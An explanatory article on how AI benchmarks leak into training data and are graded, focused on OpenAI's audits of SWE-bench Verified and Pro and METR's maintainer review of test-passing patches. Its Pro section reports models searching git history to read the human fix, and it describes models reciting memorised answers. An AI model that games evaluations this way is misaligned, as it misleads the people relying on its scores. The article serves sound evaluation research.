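# Privately written, expert-graded AI benchmarks: design and limits

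## What a benchmark is, how it leaks and how it is graded

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators take the scores as evidence of what the model can do. Many benchmarks reuse public material, such as school exams or open-source code, and have a computer score the answers. Some laboratories and independent evaluators instead pay experts to write new tasks and judge the answers. This is expensive, but OpenAI called for more of it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), where it gave up a popular coding test.

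Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from the main AI conferences. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for an ability nobody can observe directly. One of their examples is GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A problem of this kind might be: "A farmer collects 65 eggs, drops five and packs the rest in boxes of twelve. How many boxes does she fill?" The reference answer, which the benchmark's makers hold to be correct, is 5. The scoring rule is exact match, so a model earns the point only if its final number is 5. The aggregate score is the percentage of problems the model gets right.

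Exact matching is by far the most common scoring rule. Bean and colleagues found it in 81% of the benchmarks, at least for part of the scoring. Human ratings appeared in 13%, and fewer than 2% relied on them alone. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference or chance.

### How test items reach the training data

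Two students score 92% on the same exam, one by working through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses this comparison to explain the main weakness of public tests. The score alone does not distinguish the two cases, and outsiders usually cannot inspect an AI model's training data. Contamination is a model's exposure to test items, their answers or closely related material, when that exposure lets the model score by means other than the ability being tested.

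The exposure rarely requires anyone to cheat. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web by automatic programs. Suppose a research group posts its test questions and answers on a code-hosting site. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) describes several ways the test can then enter training data. The copying program may pick up the file itself, or a blog post or teaching notes that work through the questions. Someone may assemble question-and-answer pairs for a later stage of training and include items much like those in the test. Or a developer may add the test on purpose to climb a leaderboard. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through repositories, forums and derivative datasets.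 Even a careful developer who blocks the original file will therefore miss many of the copies.

Developers filter their training data, typically by searching for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders can seldom check how well this works, because most companies don't publish their training data. The makers of the language model Olmo 3 do. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text. They found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had missed these copies and has since dealt with them. The researchers also looked for reworded copies, meaning training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. They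 found these for 76% of the problems in a programming-contest benchmark and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, but Olmo 3 had scored near chance on it before the training, so the comparison is weak. When they diluted the copies to the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. A model can apparently become good at a particular test without becoming much better at the skill the test was meant to measure.

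### Authorship, secrecy and grading

People may call a benchmark "private" because its makers wrote the tasks themselves instead of taking them from published material (privately written tasks), or because the makers keep the tasks unpublished (a held-out set). These two features tend to occur together with grading by human experts, but any of the three can occur without the others.

GSM8K resembles privately written, expert-graded benchmarks only in how its problems were written. Its makers had them written from scratch, so no model could have trained on them beforehand. A computer checks the answers, and the protection against leaks ended when the makers published the problems. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an experiment in which some families of models lost up to 13% of their accuracy on a new, unpublished set built to mirror GSM8K.

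*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a set of software-repair problems, includes 858 that are kept secret so that its makers can later check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. The secret problems still come from existing software projects, with some rewriting of the descriptions, and software tests rather than experts decide whether a repair is correct. If a project's code is public, a model may have trained on the repair without having seen the test item. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds and argue that holding a test back prevents only one of them.

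Experts can also grade answers to existing, public problems. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), four people with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or the final selection for it marked AI models' proofs for problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition whose problems anyone can read. The graders practised on three problems from the year before to settle ambiguities in the marking.

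The distinction matters because each property fixes a different fault. Writing new problems does not fix a bad marking scheme, and even the best graders cannot tell from a correct proof whether the model had seen it before. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that secrecy makes results harder for outsiders to verify, a drawback that new authorship and expert grading do not share. Many benchmark makers compromise. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they commonly publish one set of tasks for quick experiments and keep another private.

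### Four ways to grade a legal memo

A benchmark task might ask a model to work as a junior lawyer and write a two-page memo for a café owner with three years left on her lease. The roof has leaked since spring, the landlord has ignored two letters, and she wants to know whether she can stop paying rent and move out. In this example, the correct advice under the applicable law is that she may leave after giving formal notice but must keep paying until then.

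The cheapest way to grade this is to reduce it to a question a computer can check, such as whether she may end the lease, yes or no. The computer compares the model's answer with the reference. (In programming, the counterpart is a software test, which runs the model's code and checks the output.) This costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it ignores the reasoning. A memo that reaches "yes" by citing an invented statute gets full marks, and a well-argued memo that reaches a defensible "no" gets none. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) cites an experiment which suggests that short answers test a different skill from essays. In it, help from GPT-4 raised law students' performance on multiple-choice questions by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays.

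Rubric grading covers the whole memo. An expert lists in advance what a good answer must contain and assigns points to each item: two for finding the repair clause, three for the notice requirement, three for the warning about unpaid rent, two for a sensible next step. A grader scores each item separately and adds up the points. Anyone who disagrees with the total can see where it came from, which is why Nagl considers rubrics the easiest form of grading to audit. Rubrics are weak where the expert overlooked something or worded an item badly. *JudgmentBench* (2026) raises the possibility that lawyers can recognise analytical depth or persuasive force when they read it but cannot itemise it beforehand. A memo can also earn most of the points despite containing a ruinous mistake. Nagl describes a Polish study of a professional exam in which an AI model, given the examiners' criteria and the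 correct legal analysis, gave three judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The human committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. The AI grader, rather than the criteria, may be partly to blame, since the committee had used the same criteria.

In holistic grading, an experienced lawyer reads the memo and gives it an overall mark, say 7 out of 10. She can credit an argument that isn't on any list of criteria, and she can fail the memo for a single fatal error however good the rest is. But nobody else can see what influenced her mark, and some of those influences may have little to do with law. In the research that Nagl collects, grades rise with an answer's length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and graders drift towards a mark they have already seen.

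In a pairwise comparison, the lawyer reads two memos written for the same café owner and says which is better, or that they tie. She needs no rating scale or list of criteria. If one memo comes from a model and the other from a human expert, the benchmark's makers can repeat the comparison over many tasks and report a win rate, the share of comparisons the model wins. The reported figure can depend on how they treat ties. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses wins 40% of the time, but "wins or ties" 60% of the time. A larger weakness of this method is that it measures only relative quality. One memo can win even if both would land the café owner in court, and a high win rate against careless human work is little evidence that the model's work is good.

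A person or a model judge (an AI model that grades other models' work) can do any of these forms of grading except answer matching. Some evaluators use both. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, three model judges first scored each proof against a rubric. The evaluators kept the lowest of the three scores, because they had found model judges too generous, and then reviewed every solution by hand. Small flaws in the wording of the rubrics were a major source of disagreement between the model judges and the human reviewers.

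### Reliability and validity

A grade is reliable if another grader would have given the same one, and valid if it measures the right thing. Validity is harder to define. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, remarks that no single definition satisfies everyone in the debate, and quotes the testing profession's own: "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. On that definition, validity depends on how a score is used, so a test is not simply valid or invalid. A mark for the café owner's memo may be good evidence of how well a model writes legal advice but poor evidence of how it would handle the client.

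Grading can easily be reliable without being valid. If graders scored the memos by word count, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would not measure the memos' quality. Real benchmarks fail in less obvious ways. A software test gives the same result every time it is run, but OpenAI found that some tests in its abandoned coding benchmark rejected working code.

In the reverse case, an expert looks at the right thing but gives noisy marks. Nagl reports a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 0 means pure noise and 1 means perfect consistency, a single professor's grade had a reliability of .58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96. So the professors were largely responding to the same things, and averaging cancelled most of the noise in their individual marks. Averaging cannot remove a bias that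 all the graders share, such as a taste for long answers. And a benchmark with the budget for only one grader per answer is left with the reliability of .58, so any single mark is weak evidence even if the graders are looking for the right qualities.

For verdicts like pass or fail, the simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can make graders look much more reliable than they are. Suppose two lawyers each read the same 100 memos, most of them poor, and each passes 10. Even if they pass entirely different memos, they agree on the 80 that both fail, so their percent agreement is 80%.

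| | Lawyer B passes | Lawyer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A passes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyer A fails | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two lawyers agree on 80 of the 100 memos, all of which they both failed. They passed none of the same memos. Two people who each passed one memo in ten at random, without reading any, would both pass a given memo 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both fail it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). They would agree 82% of the time, slightly more often than the lawyers did.

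A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the graders would agree if each guessed at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than guessing, and negative when they do worse. For the two lawyers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. If each had passed half the memos, guessing would have produced 50% agreement, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

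*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 85% of the recordings, compared with 52% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.69. When nearly all the cases are alike, the same 85% agreement can give a kappa close to zero. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the graders, so readers comparing two benchmarks by their kappas need to know how often the graders passed the work in each. Kappa is also imprecise when there are few cases. With only 20 recordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00.

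## Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create, and told other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In July it withdrew that recommendation. Both benchmarks' tasks come from the history of real software projects, which caused most of the problems.

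### How a bug report becomes a benchmark task

Open-source programmers keep much of their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can read it. When users find a bug or want a new feature, they post a description, called an issue. Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that often includes tests for the changed code. If the project's maintainers accept it, the issue is resolved.

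The original SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, turns 2,294 such episodes from 12 Python projects into tasks. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the scoring. One group of tests fails on the old code and passes after the human fix, so it checks whether the model fixed the problem. Another group passes both before and after the human fix, so it checks whether the model broke anything else. The model doesn't see the tests, and it earns the point only if all of them pass.

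Tasks of this kind take little work to create, because programmers have already written the problem, the answer and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user complains that a function ignores a setting called `copy`. One natural fix is to make the setting work, but the maintainers decided to phase it out, and their test requires a warning about this with exact wording. A model that made the setting work would fail the test, and it can't read the discussion in which the maintainers settled the wording.

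To remove such cases, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 problems from 0 to 3 on how much the description left out and how badly the tests excluded valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a problem. At least one developer objected to the tests in 61.1% of the problems and to the description in 38.3%, and 68.3% were removed overall. OpenAI took 500 of the remaining 540 or so problems and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, its main model at the time, scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the old one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks doesn't explain the whole increase.

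OpenAI warned in the same post that models trained on internet text had probably met this material before.

### The audit of February 2026

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers independently examine each of the 138 problems that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked each fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

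| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks (approx.) | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide: they check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% covers only the tasks that gave o3 trouble, where faults were most likely to turn up. The engineers found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of Verified. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the leading model's 80.9%. The engineers did not look at the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks may accept bad solutions, a fault that an audit of failures can't find.

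Three developers had approved each of the 82 tasks in 2024, when any one of them could have rejected it. Faults like these are evidently hard to spot by reading a task. For the second review, OpenAI used twice as many reviewers and had them check tasks that a strong model kept failing.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the narrow tests. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature take account of type hints, the notes programmers add to say what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed the issue happened to put part of the solution in a new function named `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. A model's code could draw correct diagrams and still fail, because the test file doesn't load without a function of that name.

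The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, it misses zero in cases where zero is a correct answer, which is easy to fix. But the human pull request resolved three issues and also extended the function to non-prime divisors. The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the fault in the description but failed the tests for the other two, which the description didn't mention.

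### What the models remembered

Some models passed tasks like these anyway. OpenAI found 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible but that its own GPT-5.2 had solved. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that a parameter of that name was added in about version 4.1. That fact is in Django's release notes, so the model's training data could have included it without including the benchmark.

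OpenAI then set up an automatic probe in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, human fix and tests. It got 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, and could change its wording and tactics. After each turn, a model judge rated how much new, task-specific information had come out. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

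Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini produced details of the task's description and fix, including the exact pattern for valid usernames. GPT-5.2 got a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It wrote the correct line of code, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. The published example for Claude is weaker. Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the code beneath it, but the fix deleted those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and a model attempting the task would have had access to them.

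So all three models had been exposed to at least some of the material. The probe doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI's post doesn't say how many tasks a model could recite, or compare success rates on those tasks and on the rest. A fix that a model reproduces after 15 turns of prompting might never appear in an ordinary attempt. But a model can also benefit from material it can't recite, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they trained Olmo 3 on reworded problems. The 31 near-impossible tasks allow a rough estimate of the effect for one model, since they added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Some of those passes may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped on tasks without flaws.

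OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. A probe without counts is too weak to support that conclusion. But the flawed tests were reason enough to stop using Verified to rank the best models.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI had designed Pro to address both problems. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale expected this to deter AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale bought from 18 startups. Scale excluded trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files.

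To make the tests fairer, Scale's staff added a list of requirements to each task description and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The tests that came with the code were therefore close to unusable unless the model was told what they would check.

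The remedy can leave a model with less to work out for itself than a programmer has with an ordinary bug report. One public task asks the model to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, the website of a competing benchmark, reproduces the prompt and counts 6,008 characters and about 39 names of code elements in it.

In February OpenAI ran its memory probe on SWE-bench Pro too. It found fewer and milder cases of memorization than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI recommended Pro on that basis, though it hadn't yet audited Pro's tests as it had Verified's. It later audited them and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which a Chinese news report dates to 9 July 2026.

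This audit began with an automatic filter, which checked the 731 public tasks and the models' attempts at them and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. AI agents ran the tests and searched the code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In parallel, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

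Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true figure may be higher. The two counts are also not fully independent, because the engineers formed a first opinion from the task itself but could consult the automatic analysis before choosing a label.

Two of the faults had come up before, though OpenAI now called narrow tests "overly strict" and classed wide tests under prompts that leave out what the tests require. It also found misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, describes one on its page *SWE-Bench Pro*. The written instructions for a task from the music server Navidrome require a function to return an empty value, but the test accepts only "1". A model that follows the instructions therefore fails the test, which the human fix passes by ignoring them.

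The remaining fault, tests that check too little, favours the models by letting incomplete work pass. An outside audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had already found many such tests. It appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. One task is to let people register on a discussion site with an invitation and no email address, but both of the relevant tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature.

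### How scores can exceed the share of sound tasks

OpenAI reports that scores on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the audit found only 482 to 531 sound tasks, depending on whose count one uses, so at least 56 to 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. The same thing happened on Verified, where Morph lists a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is 475 tasks, 57 more than the 418 in which OpenAI's engineers found no fault.

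Weak tests explain part of this, because a task with weak tests is broken but can still be easy to pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of Pro's public tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). Both numbers are too small to explain the whole excess in their respective counts.

A model can still pass a test that is too strict. It may guess from the surrounding code what the maintainers would have called a new function, and a better model will guess right more often. Guessing names is a real skill, but it isn't what people usually think the score measures. The model may also remember the name, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

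Worse, some models could look the answer up. Pro's test environments included each project's full history in git, the tool programmers use to track changes, and that history contained the later fix. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report about mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model run commands on the code. A model could search the history and read the human solution. The person who filed the report tried 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found this in 21% of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings for the same reason before OpenAI's audit.

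This leak is easy to fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific model, describes altering Pro's official environment to block access to answers, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the older test with no later history and no network access. But readers can't tell from a score alone whether the evaluator fixed the leak.

Comparing 23.3% with 80.3% also exaggerates the rise, because the two scores come from different set-ups. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score at its medium setting, with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task. At its high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% when Scale relaxed them. The 80.3% matches a score on an earlier copy of Morph's page, from June and also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, for Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's own supporting software. The best result in Scale's own runs at that time was 59.1%. A fairer estimate would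 be a rise from about 42% to about 59%.

### Public and private code

Unlike Verified, SWE-bench Pro has private tasks that can be used to check whether models do well on public tasks because they have seen the code. If so, they should do worse on code that no outsider could read. Scale has published scores on both sets, but most of them aren't comparable. Morph, for instance, lists Claude Sonnet 4's 9.1% on private code beside its 42.7% on public code, but the public score came from a run with looser limits. Under the tighter limits, Sonnet 4 had scored 17.6% on the public tasks.

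Scale ran four models with mini-swe-agent on both the public and private sets. The public scores are from Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard and the private ones from Morph's copy of the companion leaderboard, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Public code | Private code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 |
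| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 |

All four models did worse on private code, and for all but Claude the drop is larger than chance would readily explain. Contamination could cause this, but so could harder code, and Scale attributes much of the difference to the difficulty of navigating a company's software. The two sets come from different kinds of project, so the scores can't separate these explanations. The git-history leak adds to the uncertainty, because Scale hasn't said whether it ran these models before or after the leak was fixed.

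The 858 tasks that Scale keeps secret match the public ones more closely, but their code is public too, so they can't settle the question either. Scale does not plan to post their results on its public leaderboards.

### OpenAI's interest in the matter

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and a rival was ahead each time it gave one up. On Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% and GPT-5.2 had scored 80.0%, by the companies' own figures. The July decision drew mockery. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accuses OpenAI in its headline of a double standard for promoting a benchmark and then discarding it just after Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, overtook OpenAI. The headline also repeats a reader's jibe that a sore loser was rewriting the exam.

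The ranking depended on who ran the test. In the self-reported scores that Morph collects, Grok 4.5 (64.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (64.6%) are practically tied, and Claude Fable 5 is about 15 points ahead of both. In Scale's own runs, an OpenAI model still ranked first in June.

The better answer to the suspicion is that the tasks are public, so anyone can check the faults without relying on OpenAI. The import, for example, is visible in the pylint test file. The LessWrong audit called Pro much worse than Verified while OpenAI was recommending Pro. One of its examples is a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The original programmers had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests preserve the mistake, so a correct solution fails. The audit relied on Claude for at least some of its analysis, so its individual findings need checking.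 But a commenter who audited all of Pro judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's first example of a model reciting answers in the contamination study was also one of its own models.

None of this explains the timing. OpenAI endorsed Pro in February without a full audit of its tests. An outsider reported serious faults in the benchmark the next day, but OpenAI didn't retract its endorsement until July. The evidence doesn't show whether a company with a comfortable lead would have taken even longer.

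*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail, which would make motives matter less. Whoever runs a leaderboard would publish audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. The second score bears most directly on the accusation, because if the models ranked in the same order on the sound tasks, the broken ones had favoured nobody. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes such a score. According to Morph, Scale released a new version of Pro's public set in September, with 642 validated tasks.

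### OpenAI's case for privately written tasks

OpenAI drew two lessons from Verified. The first is that developers who use tasks from public sources should run extra checks for contamination. OpenAI also advised benchmark makers to password-protect their files, and AI developers to filter out any text containing a canary string, a unique marker that identifies test material. The second lesson is that automatic scoring is hard to get right. Good tests would accept any working solution, however its code was organised, and still catch shortcuts.

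OpenAI therefore argued for original benchmarks, with tasks that experts write in private and answers that people grade as a whole. It gave GDPval, its own collection of professional tasks, as its example. It conceded that the approach takes a lot of resources but called it "increasingly necessary".

Private authorship has the stronger support. If an engineer invents a task, there is no old fix for a model to remember or find in the git history. The tests should improve too. OpenAI said in July that issues and pull requests come out of long exchanges between people who know a project well, and were never meant to stand alone as benchmark tasks. Someone who writes a task for a benchmark can make the description and the tests match.

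The case for human grading is less complete. A reviewer would surely have accepted a correct pylint solution regardless of its function names. But OpenAI's audits also show that experts miss flaws. Three developers screened each task for Verified, yet 82 flawed tasks got in. On Pro, the five engineers' count of broken tasks differed from the agent-assisted researcher's by 49. In July, OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models, but did not repeat its call for holistic grading.

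*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, follows the July version of the advice. It contains 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for real open-source projects, with sealed solutions. Pigott published 24 tasks and kept 76 private. A computer still does most of the grading, but it gives partial credit, and Pigott tested the graders before using them. Each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to the untouched code. For nearly half the tasks, the graders also had to classify other patches correctly, including alternative solutions, lazy ones and deliberate attempts to cheat. Testing the pylint test in this way, with a correct solution that used another function name, would have exposed its flaw.

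Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models. This calls for some caution, because OpenAI found most of the faults in Verified in tasks that strong models fail, and about half of the new graders were never tested on the alternative patches. The graders also include conditions meant to catch work that a project's maintainers would reject. This standard is hard to put into code, since maintainers reject a good deal of work that passes every test.

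## Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Maintainers of open-source projects usually review a change before accepting it, and they may reject working code because it is clumsy or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, for which maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after allowing for their own inconsistency.

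### A first attempt in 2025

In an earlier METR experiment, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This was surprising because the best models of the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether scoring could partly explain the discrepancy. It used 18 tasks from the experiment, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts.

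METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four had passed the tests. The staff estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third as long as the original developers had spent on a typical task.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. Claude's function passed the tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer than necessary, included superfluous checks on its inputs and did not use an existing function for counting such characters. Its documentation and its own tests were also inadequate. METR estimated the repair time at 15 minutes.

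Four test-passing changes are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The reviewers also knew that a model had written the code, didn't maintain the projects themselves, and had no human-written code to compare it with. The 2026 study avoided all of these problems.

### Four maintainers and 95 tasks

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs software tests. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 and four Claude models had written the solutions in earlier test runs by Epoch AI, another research organisation.

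The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 31 seem to have failed the tests, since METR's counts of test-passing changes for the five models add up to 265. In its main analysis, METR uses only the changes that passed and assumes that maintainers would have rejected all the others.

METR mixed in 47 randomly chosen original human solutions and told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. For each change, a maintainer either accepted it or asked for revisions, gave the main reason for any refusal, and rated from 0% to 100% how close the change was to being mergeable. Maintainers made the decision holistically, with no formula connecting it to the reasons or the rating.

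Some of the rules favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. All four of the changes from 2025 that passed the tests had this fault.

The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might recognise the style of AI-written code or remember an old human fix. Maintainers also saw several solutions to the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of this in their decisions.

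### The gap and the reasons for it

After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher with the tests than with the maintainers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 30 points. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI-written changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

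METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
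| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The individual horizons are rough, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. But the maintainers' figure is lower for every model, and far lower for the later ones.

Maintainers rejected some changes only for code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards. They rejected others because they thought the change broke something else in the project or failed to fix the reported problem. These functional faults are more damaging to the benchmark, because its tests are supposed to catch them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its test-passing changes. The later Claude models improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker.

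The maintainers couldn't run the projects' tests, so they relied on reading the code to judge whether a change was faulty. But there is independent evidence that the tests miss real faults. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced a tool that writes new tests to find cases where a model's solution and the human one behave differently, and it exposed incorrect solutions that had passed the benchmark. The study also found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix modified, so a model can break another part of the project and still pass if the tests for that part are in a different file.

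A gap like this could arise merely because reviewers demand perfection. To test for this, METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this threshold, but the models' scores by the same standard were still only about half their test scores.

### Adjusting for good work that reviewers reject

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, although their own projects had already merged them all. Most of the rejected changes must have been close to acceptable, since the average rating for human work was 90%. Perhaps the maintainers' standards had risen, or another maintainer would have accepted the same small flaws. METR gave each change to only one maintainer, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would have agreed.

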